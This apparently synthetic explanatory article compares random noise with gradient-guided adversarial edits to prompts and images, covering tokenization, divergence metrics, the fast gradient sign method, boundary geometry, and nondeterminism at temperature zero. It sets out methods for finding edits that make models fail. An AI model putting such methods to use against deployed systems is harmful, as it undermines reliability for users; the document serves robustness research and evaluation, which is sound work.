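# Random noise and gradient-based attacks on language model prompts

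## What counts as a small change to a prompt and as a changed output

A large language model is a program that answers a prompt by continuing its text. The answer depends on the exact characters of the prompt, so a typo or doubled letter that a human reader would skip over sometimes changes it. Such edits can happen by chance, as when a user hits the wrong key, or come from an algorithm that searches for the edit most likely to make the model fail. Robustness researchers measure how much the output changes under each kind of edit.

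The question came from research on image classifiers. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) recounts how these classifiers proved vulnerable to small, deliberately computed perturbations. The methods did not carry over directly to text because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts.

### From prompt to output

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests 14 models on 40 easy questions, one of which is the prompt "The capital of France is". A tokenizer first cuts this string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. For example, it can split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024, *From Tokens to Words*). The prompt about France contains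 only frequent words, so a typical byte-pair tokenizer cuts it into five tokens, one per word. Vocabulary sizes among the 14 tokenizers in *TokSuite* range from 259 entries for ByT5, which works on single bytes, to more than 256,000.

Each token has an integer ID, which the model uses to look up a row in a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of numbers. After this lookup, the model computes with the five vectors, not the letters.

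The layers of the network transform these vectors and, at the last position, produce one score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that "Paris" has a logit of 6.0 and "the" has a logit of 5.5. "Paris" is then about 1.65 times as probable as "the". Greedy decoding appends the most probable token, runs the model again, and repeats until the model produces a stop signal. Other decoding methods draw the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different outputs.

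Suppose a typo lowers the logit of "Paris" by 0.6. The token "the" now has the highest logit, so the model writes "the city of Paris", and every later token follows a different beginning. This is why a small shift in the logits often has no visible effect but occasionally changes the whole sentence.

### Measuring the change to the prompt

The simplest measure of a change to a prompt is the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Capitall", a historical spelling that Altıntaş and colleagues tested, is at distance one from "capital" because it adds one letter.

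The same edit is larger when measured in tokens. Most of the tokenizers in TokSuite split "capitall" into "capit" and "all". This replaces one familiar token with two unrelated ones, lengthens the prompt from five tokens to six, and shifts everything after the typo by one position. Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, encodes "doctor" as a single token but splits the typo "doctro" into three: "do", "ct" and "ro". For ByT5, the same typo changes only two of the six bytes.

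An edit budget is the number or share of units that a perturbation may change. Its effect depends heavily on the unit, so comparisons at equal budgets have to use the same unit. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to Wikipedia text and ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the result. They replaced each character with a probability of 5% in one condition and each token with a probability of 5% in another. A seven-letter word such as "capital" has only about a 70% chance of surviving 5% character noise unchanged, so the character condition damages far more words. The generated text changed correspondingly more under character noise, by 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 under token noise.

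Another way to measure a change to a prompt is the distance between embeddings, such as the length of the vector from the old token's embedding to the new one's. This works well when one token replaces another. When the number of tokens changes, the vectors of the two prompts no longer match up position by position. Chan and colleagues had this problem when they compared the model's internal states. They cut all inputs to 128 tokens, which made the sizes match but, as they acknowledge, did not align the words.

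Distance at the input is also a poor guide to how much of a change remains in the deeper layers. Kaplan and colleagues artificially split words that are normally one token and checked whether the internal state at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the original word. In Llama2-7B, it was for over 80% of the words at the best layer. When typos caused the split, the figure was about 40%. So the model sometimes recovers the original word from a misspelling, but less reliably than from a correctly spelt word that has been split.

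None of these measures shows how much the meaning of a prompt changes. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is". This edit changes one character and swaps one ordinary token for another, but it made 6 of the 14 models change from a right answer to a wrong one. Conversely, Chen and colleagues list replacing "summarize" with "outline", which changes most of the letters but leaves the instruction nearly the same.

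### Measuring the change to the output

Whether an output has changed depends on what the experimenter compares. The strictest test asks whether the wording is identical. A looser one extracts the final answer and ignores the rest. Output divergence, which Chan and colleagues use, gives a degree of change in wording. It is the edit distance between the outputs for the clean and the changed prompt, divided by the longer length:

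$$\text{divergence}(y, \hat{y}) = \frac{\text{EditDistance}(y, \hat{y})}{\max(|y|, |\hat{y}|)}$$

For the prompt about France, with "Paris" as the original output and lengths in characters, three possible outputs after an edit compare as follows.

| Output after the edit | Output divergence | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | same |
| the city of Paris | 12/17 = 0.71 | same |
| Parma | 2/5 = 0.40 | different |

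The harmless rewording produces a larger divergence than the mistake, so the size of the divergence doesn't show whether the model's answer is still correct.

The usual measure over a whole test set is accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy can hide changes, because edits that make some answers wrong may make others right. Ye, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs*, gave an early version of ChatGPT 39,253 multiple-choice questions and inserted random characters into some of the words. The error rate rose only from 40.19% to 41.63%, but the model switched to a different option on 27.45% of the questions. It is unclear how many of these switches the edits caused, because a model that samples its output will switch some answers anyway, and the comparison has no figure for repeated runs on unedited questions.

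Two further measures build on accuracy. Altıntaş and colleagues report the relative accuracy drop, which is the loss in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs handled correctly before an attack that the model handles wrongly after it. The two measures differ when an edit also corrects some wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and an edit spoils 25 of those while fixing 5 of the others. Accuracy falls to 60%, the relative drop is 0.25, and the attack success rate is 25/80, or 0.31. Unlike the attack success rate, the relative drop can be negative. ByT5's model scored −0.11, an improvement, on text with invisible zero-width characters.

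The last measure needs no answer key. Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is how surprised a model is by a text, averaged per token:

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\log\frac{1}{q_1} + \log\frac{1}{q_2} + \dots + \log\frac{1}{q_n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $q_1$ to $q_n$ are the probabilities the model gave to each token based on the ones before it. Chan and colleagues measured an NLL of 3.92 for GPT-2 on clean text, or a typical probability of about 1 in 50 per token. With half the tokens replaced at random, the NLL rose to 10.24, or roughly 1 in 28,000. If the scored text includes the edits, part of any rise comes from the low probability of the inserted tokens, so a higher NLL need not mean a worse answer.

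NLL and output divergence do not always rise together. When Chan and colleagues raised the rate of character noise from 30% to 50%, divergence rose from 0.88 to 0.93 while NLL fell from 7.21 to 6.73. Replacing half the words produced about the same divergence as replacing half the tokens (0.66 and 0.67), but NLL was 8.56 for words and 10.24 for tokens. Two experiments can therefore rank the same perturbations differently if one reports only NLL and the other only divergence.

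### The average edit and the worst edit

Write $x$ for a prompt, $f(x)$ for the output under whichever comparison the experimenter has chosen, and $x'$ for an edited copy. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(f(x') \neq f(x))$ equals 1 if the output changed and 0 if it did not. For random edits the natural quantity is the average of this indicator:

$$A(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(f(x') \neq f(x))\right]$$

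The average runs over edited copies drawn by some random procedure, such as "replace one character, chosen by chance". Average-case robustness is $1 - A(x)$, the chance that the output survives. For an adversary the relevant quantity is the maximum of the same indicator over the set $B(x)$ of all edited copies within the budget:

$$W(x) = \max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}(f(x') \neq f(x))$$

$W(x)$ is either 0 or 1. It is 0 when no edit within the budget changes the output, which means the prompt is robust in the worst case.

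An average cannot exceed a maximum over the same set, so $A(x) \leq W(x)$, and any positive average proves that a damaging edit exists. In practice, a single observed change is enough to prove this. Both proofs require that the random edits stay within the budget and that the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. Noise with a fixed probability per character can exceed the budget, because an unlucky draw can change more characters than the nominal share. If the model's output varies for the same prompt, an observed change may have nothing to do with the edit.

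A low average error does not imply a low maximum. The prompt about France has 24 characters. If each can be replaced with any of 94 other keyboard characters, there are 2,256 possible single substitutions. If exactly one of them makes the model answer wrongly, the average error is about 0.0004, but the maximum is 1. A tester who tried 100 random substitutions would have about a 4% chance of finding the bad one.

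If any of five tokens in a prompt can be replaced from a vocabulary of about 50,000 (close to GPT-2's), there are about 250,000 possible single replacements and 25 billion double ones. Suppose 1,000 random single replacements all leave the answer unchanged. By the usual statistical bound, we can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of single replacements change the answer, but that could still be around 750 replacements. They are ruled out only if the true rate is exactly zero and the sampling procedure can produce every allowed edit. Chan and colleagues likewise note that their random edits "need not approximate" the worst case.

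A published figure usually averages over the prompts in a test set as well as over edits, so the same figure can describe very different situations. If 5% of random edits change the answer across 100 prompts, that could mean that every edit changes the answer for five prompts and no edit does for the other 95. It could also mean that about 5% of the edits to each prompt change its answer, in which case an adversary who can search for those edits will succeed on all 100.

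### Gradients and access to the model

Trying all 250,000 replacements one by one is slow, and trying 25 billion is hopeless. A gradient makes the search much cheaper. Let the loss $L$ be a number that is high when the model does badly, for example the NLL of the correct answer "Paris". The gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding $e$ is a list of slopes. For each number in the embedding it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Replacing one token by another moves the embedding from $e_{\text{old}}$ to $e_{\text{new}}$, and the slopes yield an estimate of the effect:

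$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient at all five positions, and the effect of every possible single replacement can then be estimated by multiplication. Without this approximation, each possible replacement would need a separate forward pass, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes in its account of the 2018 method HotFlip. The estimates are less accurate because gradients describe tiny steps and replacing one token with another is a larger step, so the replacement with the highest estimate may do little.

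The backward pass requires access to the model's weights and architecture. Researchers call this white-box access, and anyone who downloads an open model has it. Under black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read what comes back. Ye and colleagues worked this way because they could reach ChatGPT only through an interface. Black-box testers can apply random edits. They can also optimise by trying edits and keeping those that do the most harm, but this takes many queries. They can always compare final answers, but they can compute NLL only if the interface returns token probabilities.

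A middle course is to compute gradients on one model and use the resulting edits on another. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) did a version of this with Google's Gemma 2 models in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They gave the models definitions such as "a young swan" and expected the word, here "cygnet". They used gradients from the smallest model to choose the most important word in the definition, then inserted a random letter at a random place in that word, turning "young" into "youneg", for instance. On questions that each model had answered perfectly without typos, accuracy fell to 0.86 for the smallest model, 0.93 for the middle one and 0.95 for the largest. Larger models may cope better with typos, but the two larger ones also had the advantage that the gradients came from a different model. The edits were partly random and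 partly optimised, which is easy to overlook when an experiment describes its perturbations only as typos.

Using gradients does not guarantee finding the worst edit either. *Adv-BERT* (2020) reports that BERT, an older language model, classified sentiment with 92.9% accuracy when the text had no typos. Accuracy fell to 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word, and to 69.0% with one typo in a word chosen for its large gradient. From the seventh typo on, however, accuracy stayed at 53.0% with the gradient-guided procedure, while it kept falling with random placement and reached 39.3% at ten typos. The worst case at ten typos must be at least as bad as the random result, so the gradient-guided search missed it. A damaging edit may therefore exist even when an attack fails or random edits do little damage on average.

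## Image classifiers under random noise and gradient attacks

Researchers first measured the gap between harmless average edits and damaging worst-case edits in image classifiers. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns a label such as "panda". An adversary can change all these numbers by a tiny amount at once, altering the whole picture without a visible effect.

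Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that gives an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $d$ values per image, the problem is:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the vector $r$. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for neural networks, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser. For every image they tried, they found a change that caused a misclassification. With AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel value, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a typical digital image.

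The comparison with random noise used MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. One network misclassified 2.0% of the unaltered test images. Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve, added to every pixel) with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the error only to 2.2%, and noise of 0.1 raised it to 2.6%. Optimised changes with an average size of 0.062 raised it to 100%. The search enlarged each change until the network misclassified the image, so the error was certain to reach 100% and the informative figure is the size needed. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

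The optimised changes also caused errors in other networks. Szegedy and colleagues scaled the changes computed for this network up to a size of 0.1. The scaled changes caused 98% error in a network with different layer sizes trained on the same images, and 43% in a network trained on an entirely separate set. Gaussian noise of that size caused less than 3% error in both. So the damaging directions depend partly on the task and the training method, not only on one set of weights.

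### The fast gradient sign method

The 2013 paper suggested that adversarial images sit in rare "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, along with an attack that needs only one gradient:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

$J$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y$ is the correct label, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value in the image and keeps only the signs. The attacker then adds $\epsilon$ to each value with a positive gradient and subtracts $\epsilon$ from each value with a negative one.

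With $\epsilon = 0.007$, the attack changed the label that GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, gave to a picture of a panda, though the original and altered pictures look identical. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. A single-layer classifier then misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4% and assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers.

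### Why the sign of the gradient beats random signs

Their explanation starts from a linear score, $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and an adversary wants to raise it. The gradient of the score is just $w$, so the best change within the budget is $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. Every term then contributes a positive amount:

$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

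Now replace the signs of $w$ with coin flips $s_i = \pm 1$. Each value still changes by exactly $\epsilon$, so the budget is the same, but about half the terms raise the score and half lower it. The average effect is zero. The variances of independent terms add up, which gives a typical effect (one standard deviation) of

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \epsilon^2 w_i^2} = \epsilon \|w\|_2$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. Suppose every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, and each value changes by $\epsilon = 1/255$, a single brightness step. Changes that follow the gradient signs move the score by $150{,}528/255$, or about 590. Changes with random signs typically move it by $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 1.5. The gradient's effect is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, about 388.

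If the picture's score is 100 away from the point where the label changes, the adversary needs only about a sixth of the permitted change. With random signs, the change in score would have to be about 66 standard deviations from its average, which will never happen in practice. The ratio $\sqrt{d}$ is the largest possible. It holds when all weights are equal in size, and it shrinks when a few inputs have most of the total weight. If only 100 weights were non-zero and those were equal in size, the ratio would be 10.

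Because of this cancellation, training on random noise should also give little protection, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They trained one maxout network on images with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of the gradient-sign images, compared with 89.4% for the network with ordinary training. A network trained with noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ misclassified 90.4%. The error fell to 17.9% when they trained on gradient-sign images recomputed throughout training, a method called adversarial training.

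Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible inputs divides into regions and the network computes a different linear function in each. Under the strict form of the explanation, an image and its adversarial copy should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two lay in different regions, and that the line along the gradient sign crossed significantly more region borders than a line in a random direction. This rules out the strict form. It is less damaging to the $\sqrt{d}$ argument, which depends on the surface between one label and another being nearly flat, because a line can cross many borders while the function bends only slightly at each.

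### The gap for curved boundaries

That surface is the decision boundary, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how flat it has to be. They compared the sizes of changes that are just large enough to alter the label. Let $r^*$ be the shortest such change in any direction, so its length is the distance from the image to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, only the part of a change that points straight towards it brings the image closer. A step in a random direction in $d$ dimensions typically moves the image only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the step's length towards the boundary, so the image must travel about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far to reach it.

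Their theorem covers a whole range between chance and choice. Draw $m$ directions at random, and let an adversary look for the shortest damaging change, $r_S$, that combines only those directions. With $m = 1$ this is random noise, and with $m = d$ it is an unrestricted attack. If the boundaries are smooth and flat enough, then with high probability:

$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\,\|r^*\|_2 \;\leq\; \|r_S\|_2 \;\leq\; 1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\,\|r^*\|_2$$

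The factors $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and on the accepted chance of failure, but not on $d$. Both are close to 1 once $m$ reaches a few hundred. For $m = 1$ they are far apart, because a single random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only at a great distance.

To define "flat enough", take any point on the boundary between two labels and fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and otherwise stays on one side. Do this on both sides and keep the smaller radius. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere along the boundary. The condition is

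$$\kappa \,\|r^k\|_2 \leq \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

where $r^k$ is the shortest change that puts label $k$ ahead of the original label. It must hold for every label whose boundary is near enough to matter. For purely random noise this is a severe demand. With $d = 150{,}528$ and $m = 1$, the radius has to be more than 750,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each. When the adversary controlled 1% of the dimensions, the formula gave a factor of 10, and the measured averages lay between 10.4 and 11.0. The fit is very close, but the measurements stopped at 1%. For a single random direction, they showed one example, in which noise had to become clearly visible before the network classified a cauliflower as an artichoke. They also estimated the curvature from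 two-dimensional slices through the input space, and the values satisfied the condition when $m$ was a thousandth of $d$ but not when $m = 1$. The full $\sqrt{d}$ gap for trained networks is therefore a plausible extrapolation. The factor of 10 is worrying even without it, because a small, mostly random change can do damage if an adversary controls a little of it.

### From the error rate under noise to the nearest error

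Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in the opposite direction: they started from how often noise causes an error and inferred how close the nearest error must be. Take a flat boundary at distance $D$ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The part of the noise that points towards the boundary is a single Gaussian number, also with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. An error occurs when this number exceeds $D$. If $\mu$ is the error rate and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $t$, then $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, or

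$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Suppose a classifier of small colour pictures with 3,072 values each has a 1% error rate under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. The formula gives a distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. The noise vector has a typical length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072}$, or 5.54, which is more than 20 times as long. A small error rate under heavy noise therefore implies an error very close to the clean image.

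To check this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate for each test image, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the result back within the budget after each one. On CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), most images fell close to the line for a flat boundary, but individual images can stray far from it. For one picture of a panda, they used the noisy copies labelled "miniature poodle" to predict that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189, and a search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

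They also give a result that needs no assumption about the classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from geometry, if the error rate among noisy copies of an image is $\mu$ (below one half), then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. The guarantee applies to the noisy copies, but for the clean image, the link between error rate and distance to an error still depends on a nearly flat boundary.

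The two kinds of robustness are connected because both improve when the boundary moves away from the image. However, even large reductions in the error rate under noise move the nearest error relatively little. In the example with $\sigma = 0.1$, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.31. Cutting it to one in a million, a ten-thousandfold improvement, moves the nearest error to 0.48, about twice the original distance. This fits the weak protection that Goodfellow and colleagues got from noise training. The connection also explains why noise can still help a defender, as in smoothing, where a model takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image.

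### Fog, blur and other common corruptions

Gaussian noise is only one way an image can change without an adversary. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set that measures average-case robustness by applying 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression.

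If the connection were general, training against gradient attacks should help with all of these corruptions. Ford and colleagues checked this on the CIFAR-10 version of the test. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities, for networks trained in three ways.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on Gaussian noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
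| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| All corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Both treatments help greatly against noise and glass blur but do clear harm under fog and changed contrast, a difference that doesn't show in the overall average. The geometric argument covers noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Fog and contrast changes shift large areas of the picture together, so the argument gives no reason to expect an improvement there.

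MNIST is an exception even for noise. An adversarially trained network resisted small changes to each pixel, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to round pixels to black or white, which removes any change below a threshold but fails against larger ones. This rounding also violates the assumption that the decision boundary is nearly flat.

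Ford and colleagues recommend noise as a quick test of proposed defences. Several published defences had made gradients useless to the attacker without removing the errors, and none of those they examined improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Failing this test is much stronger evidence about a defence than passing it, because a defence can make a network more stable under common changes and still leave it vulnerable to an adversary. Hendrycks and Dietterich examined one such defence, adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers had already broken with stronger attacks. On sequences of slightly altered pictures, a network with this defence changed its label 41% less often than the same network without it.

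Even average-case scores depend on details that seem trivial. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noise on ImageNet photographs with severe Gaussian noise. It classified 57% correctly when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% when the images came from the published files, which had the same corruption but had been JPEG-compressed. Humans can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and no adversary chose it to fool the network.

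### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

These experiments date from 2013 to 2019. Since then, researchers have standardised the attacks, and adversarial training has produced classifiers that withstand many of them. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. For CIFAR-10, with attacks allowed to change each value by up to 8/255, *VanillaBench* counts 98 robust models published between 2018 and 2024.

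*Auto-ART* (2026) includes ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models. The weakest, from 2020, has an accuracy of 43.21% under attack, and the strongest, from 2023, has 70.69%. The undefended network that Ford and colleagues used classified 95% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, which is about 24 percentage points higher than the strongest model's accuracy under attack.

Photographs are harder to classify under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images, with each pixel value changed by at most 4/255. A 2023 model with 50 million parameters classified 75.0% of the clean images correctly and 53.6% under AutoAttack. A larger model from 2022 classified 75.3% of the clean images correctly and 38.8% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack searches for damaging changes but can miss some, so the worst-case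 accuracy of both models may be lower.

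## Identical prompts, extra spaces and changes of format

Unlike an image classifier, which produces one label per picture, a language model produces hundreds of tokens per answer, and two answers to the same prompt can diverge at any of them. An experiment on noisy prompts therefore needs a baseline measurement of how much the output varies without noise.

### One prompt, a thousand runs

The usual way to remove chance from a model's output is to set the temperature to zero. The software divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so lower values favour the most probable token more strongly, and zero stands for greedy decoding. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of this setting on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature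 zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". The model then continued with "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other 8.

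The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and language models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can represent only steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078, between 1 and 2. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives about 1.0078. If the 1 comes earlier, each small number is less than half a step and is lost to rounding, so the sum stays at 1. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, and computing each logit takes an enormous number of them.

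Researchers disagree about why the order of additions varies between runs. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the timing of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab disputes this common explanation. When its researchers multiplied the same matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. They attribute the variation to batch size instead. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot see or control.

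The researchers then rewrote the operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical, which is strong evidence for their explanation, at least on fixed hardware. The new operations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, a slowdown of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later version. Switching to another type of GPU can still change the output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to solve this by restricting the arithmetic to operations that give the same bits on every GPU.

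### Near-ties between tokens

Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the text only where two tokens have nearly equal logits. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two runs on the same question produced the same text up to a certain point. In one run, the model then gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked different words in the two runs.

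Under softmax, the gap between two logits is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. The gap was $\ln(49.75/43.91)$, or about 0.125, in the first run and practically zero in the second. BF16 represents numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of exactly 0.125. If the two logits lay in that range, a single rounding step would explain the swap.

From then on the two runs continue from different words and may drift further apart with every token.

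Suppose that each token has a 0.5% chance of such a swap and that swaps are independent. The chance that a 200-token answer contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{200} \approx 0.63$$

At 1,000 tokens it is above 99%. Real swaps, however, cluster at the few places where the model has a near-tie, so the length of a text is only a rough guide to how stable it is. If the runs in the Feynman test had diverged from the most common text at a constant rate, that rate would have been about 0.26% per token, and about 230 runs would have diverged within the first 102 tokens, but none did.

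Yuan and colleagues measured the effect for four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, all with greedy decoding. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of its outputs diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps. On the harder problems of AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the lengths of its BF16 outputs for the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The average was 211 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size that answers without long reasoning.

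### Different wording, same answer

The final answer changes far less often than the wording, mainly because most swapped tokens don't determine the answer. For example, one output may say Feynman was born in Queens and another New York City, but both are right because Queens is part of the city. When one token is clearly favored at the point that decides the answer, its logit lead is much too large for rounding errors to reverse. A lead of 3 makes that token about 20 times as probable as the next. Different chains of reasoning can also reach the same answer.

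The MATH500 figures fit this. Although over 90% of the reasoning model's texts diverged, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. But total accuracy hides changes in opposite directions. A short calculation gives an estimate of their number. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model solves problem $i$ in a given run. If the problems vary independently, the number of correct answers has a variance of $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, and the expected number of problems that one run solves and another doesn't is exactly twice that:

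$$\sum_i 2p_i(1-p_i) = 2\,\text{Var}(\text{number correct})$$

A standard deviation of 1.04 points is 5.2 problems out of 500, and its square is about 27. Two runs should therefore disagree on about twice that many problems, 54, or 11%. This is a rough estimate from 12 set-ups, but it suggests that individual results are about ten times less stable than the standard deviation makes them appear.

Anyone who measures the effect of an edit has to subtract this variation. Let $b$ be the share of outputs that change when the same prompt runs again, and $c$ the share that change after an edit. If the two causes act independently and changed texts do not return to the original wording, the share due to the edit alone is

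$$e = \frac{c - b}{1 - b}$$

For example, if 20% of outputs change on a rerun and 30% change after adding a space, the space accounts for 12.5%. When $b$ is above 90%, as for the reasoning model in BF16, comparing the wording of outputs is nearly useless. Researchers can instead compare final answers, or run the model with fixed batch sizes or higher precision. At a minimum, they should rerun the unedited prompt as often as they run the edited ones.

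### Spaces, separators and letter case

Even a barely visible edit, such as adding a space to the end of a prompt, can affect a model's output, because many tokenizers store a word together with the space before it. After "The capital of France is", for example, the natural next token is a space and "Paris" combined. If the prompt already ends with a space, this token no longer fits, and the model has to continue a sequence of tokens that was probably rare in its training text.

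In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) varied the prompts for a range of text classification tasks. They found that even adding a space to the end of a prompt could change the label a model assigned. Asking for the answer in XML, a markup format that programs can read, affected the labels much more drastically.

The layout of a prompt offers many more such choices. A prompt with a few worked examples has to mark where each question ends and its answer begins. One person might write "Question:" and "Answer:" on separate lines, and another might write both in capitals with a dash between them. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) introduced FormatSpread, a method that samples plausible formats for a task, tests a model on them and reports the range of its performance. The method doesn't need access to the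 model's weights.

Formatting still mattered with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, or instruction tuning (additional training on following instructions). How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another. If researchers compare two models in a single format, the choice of format may therefore determine which one scores higher.

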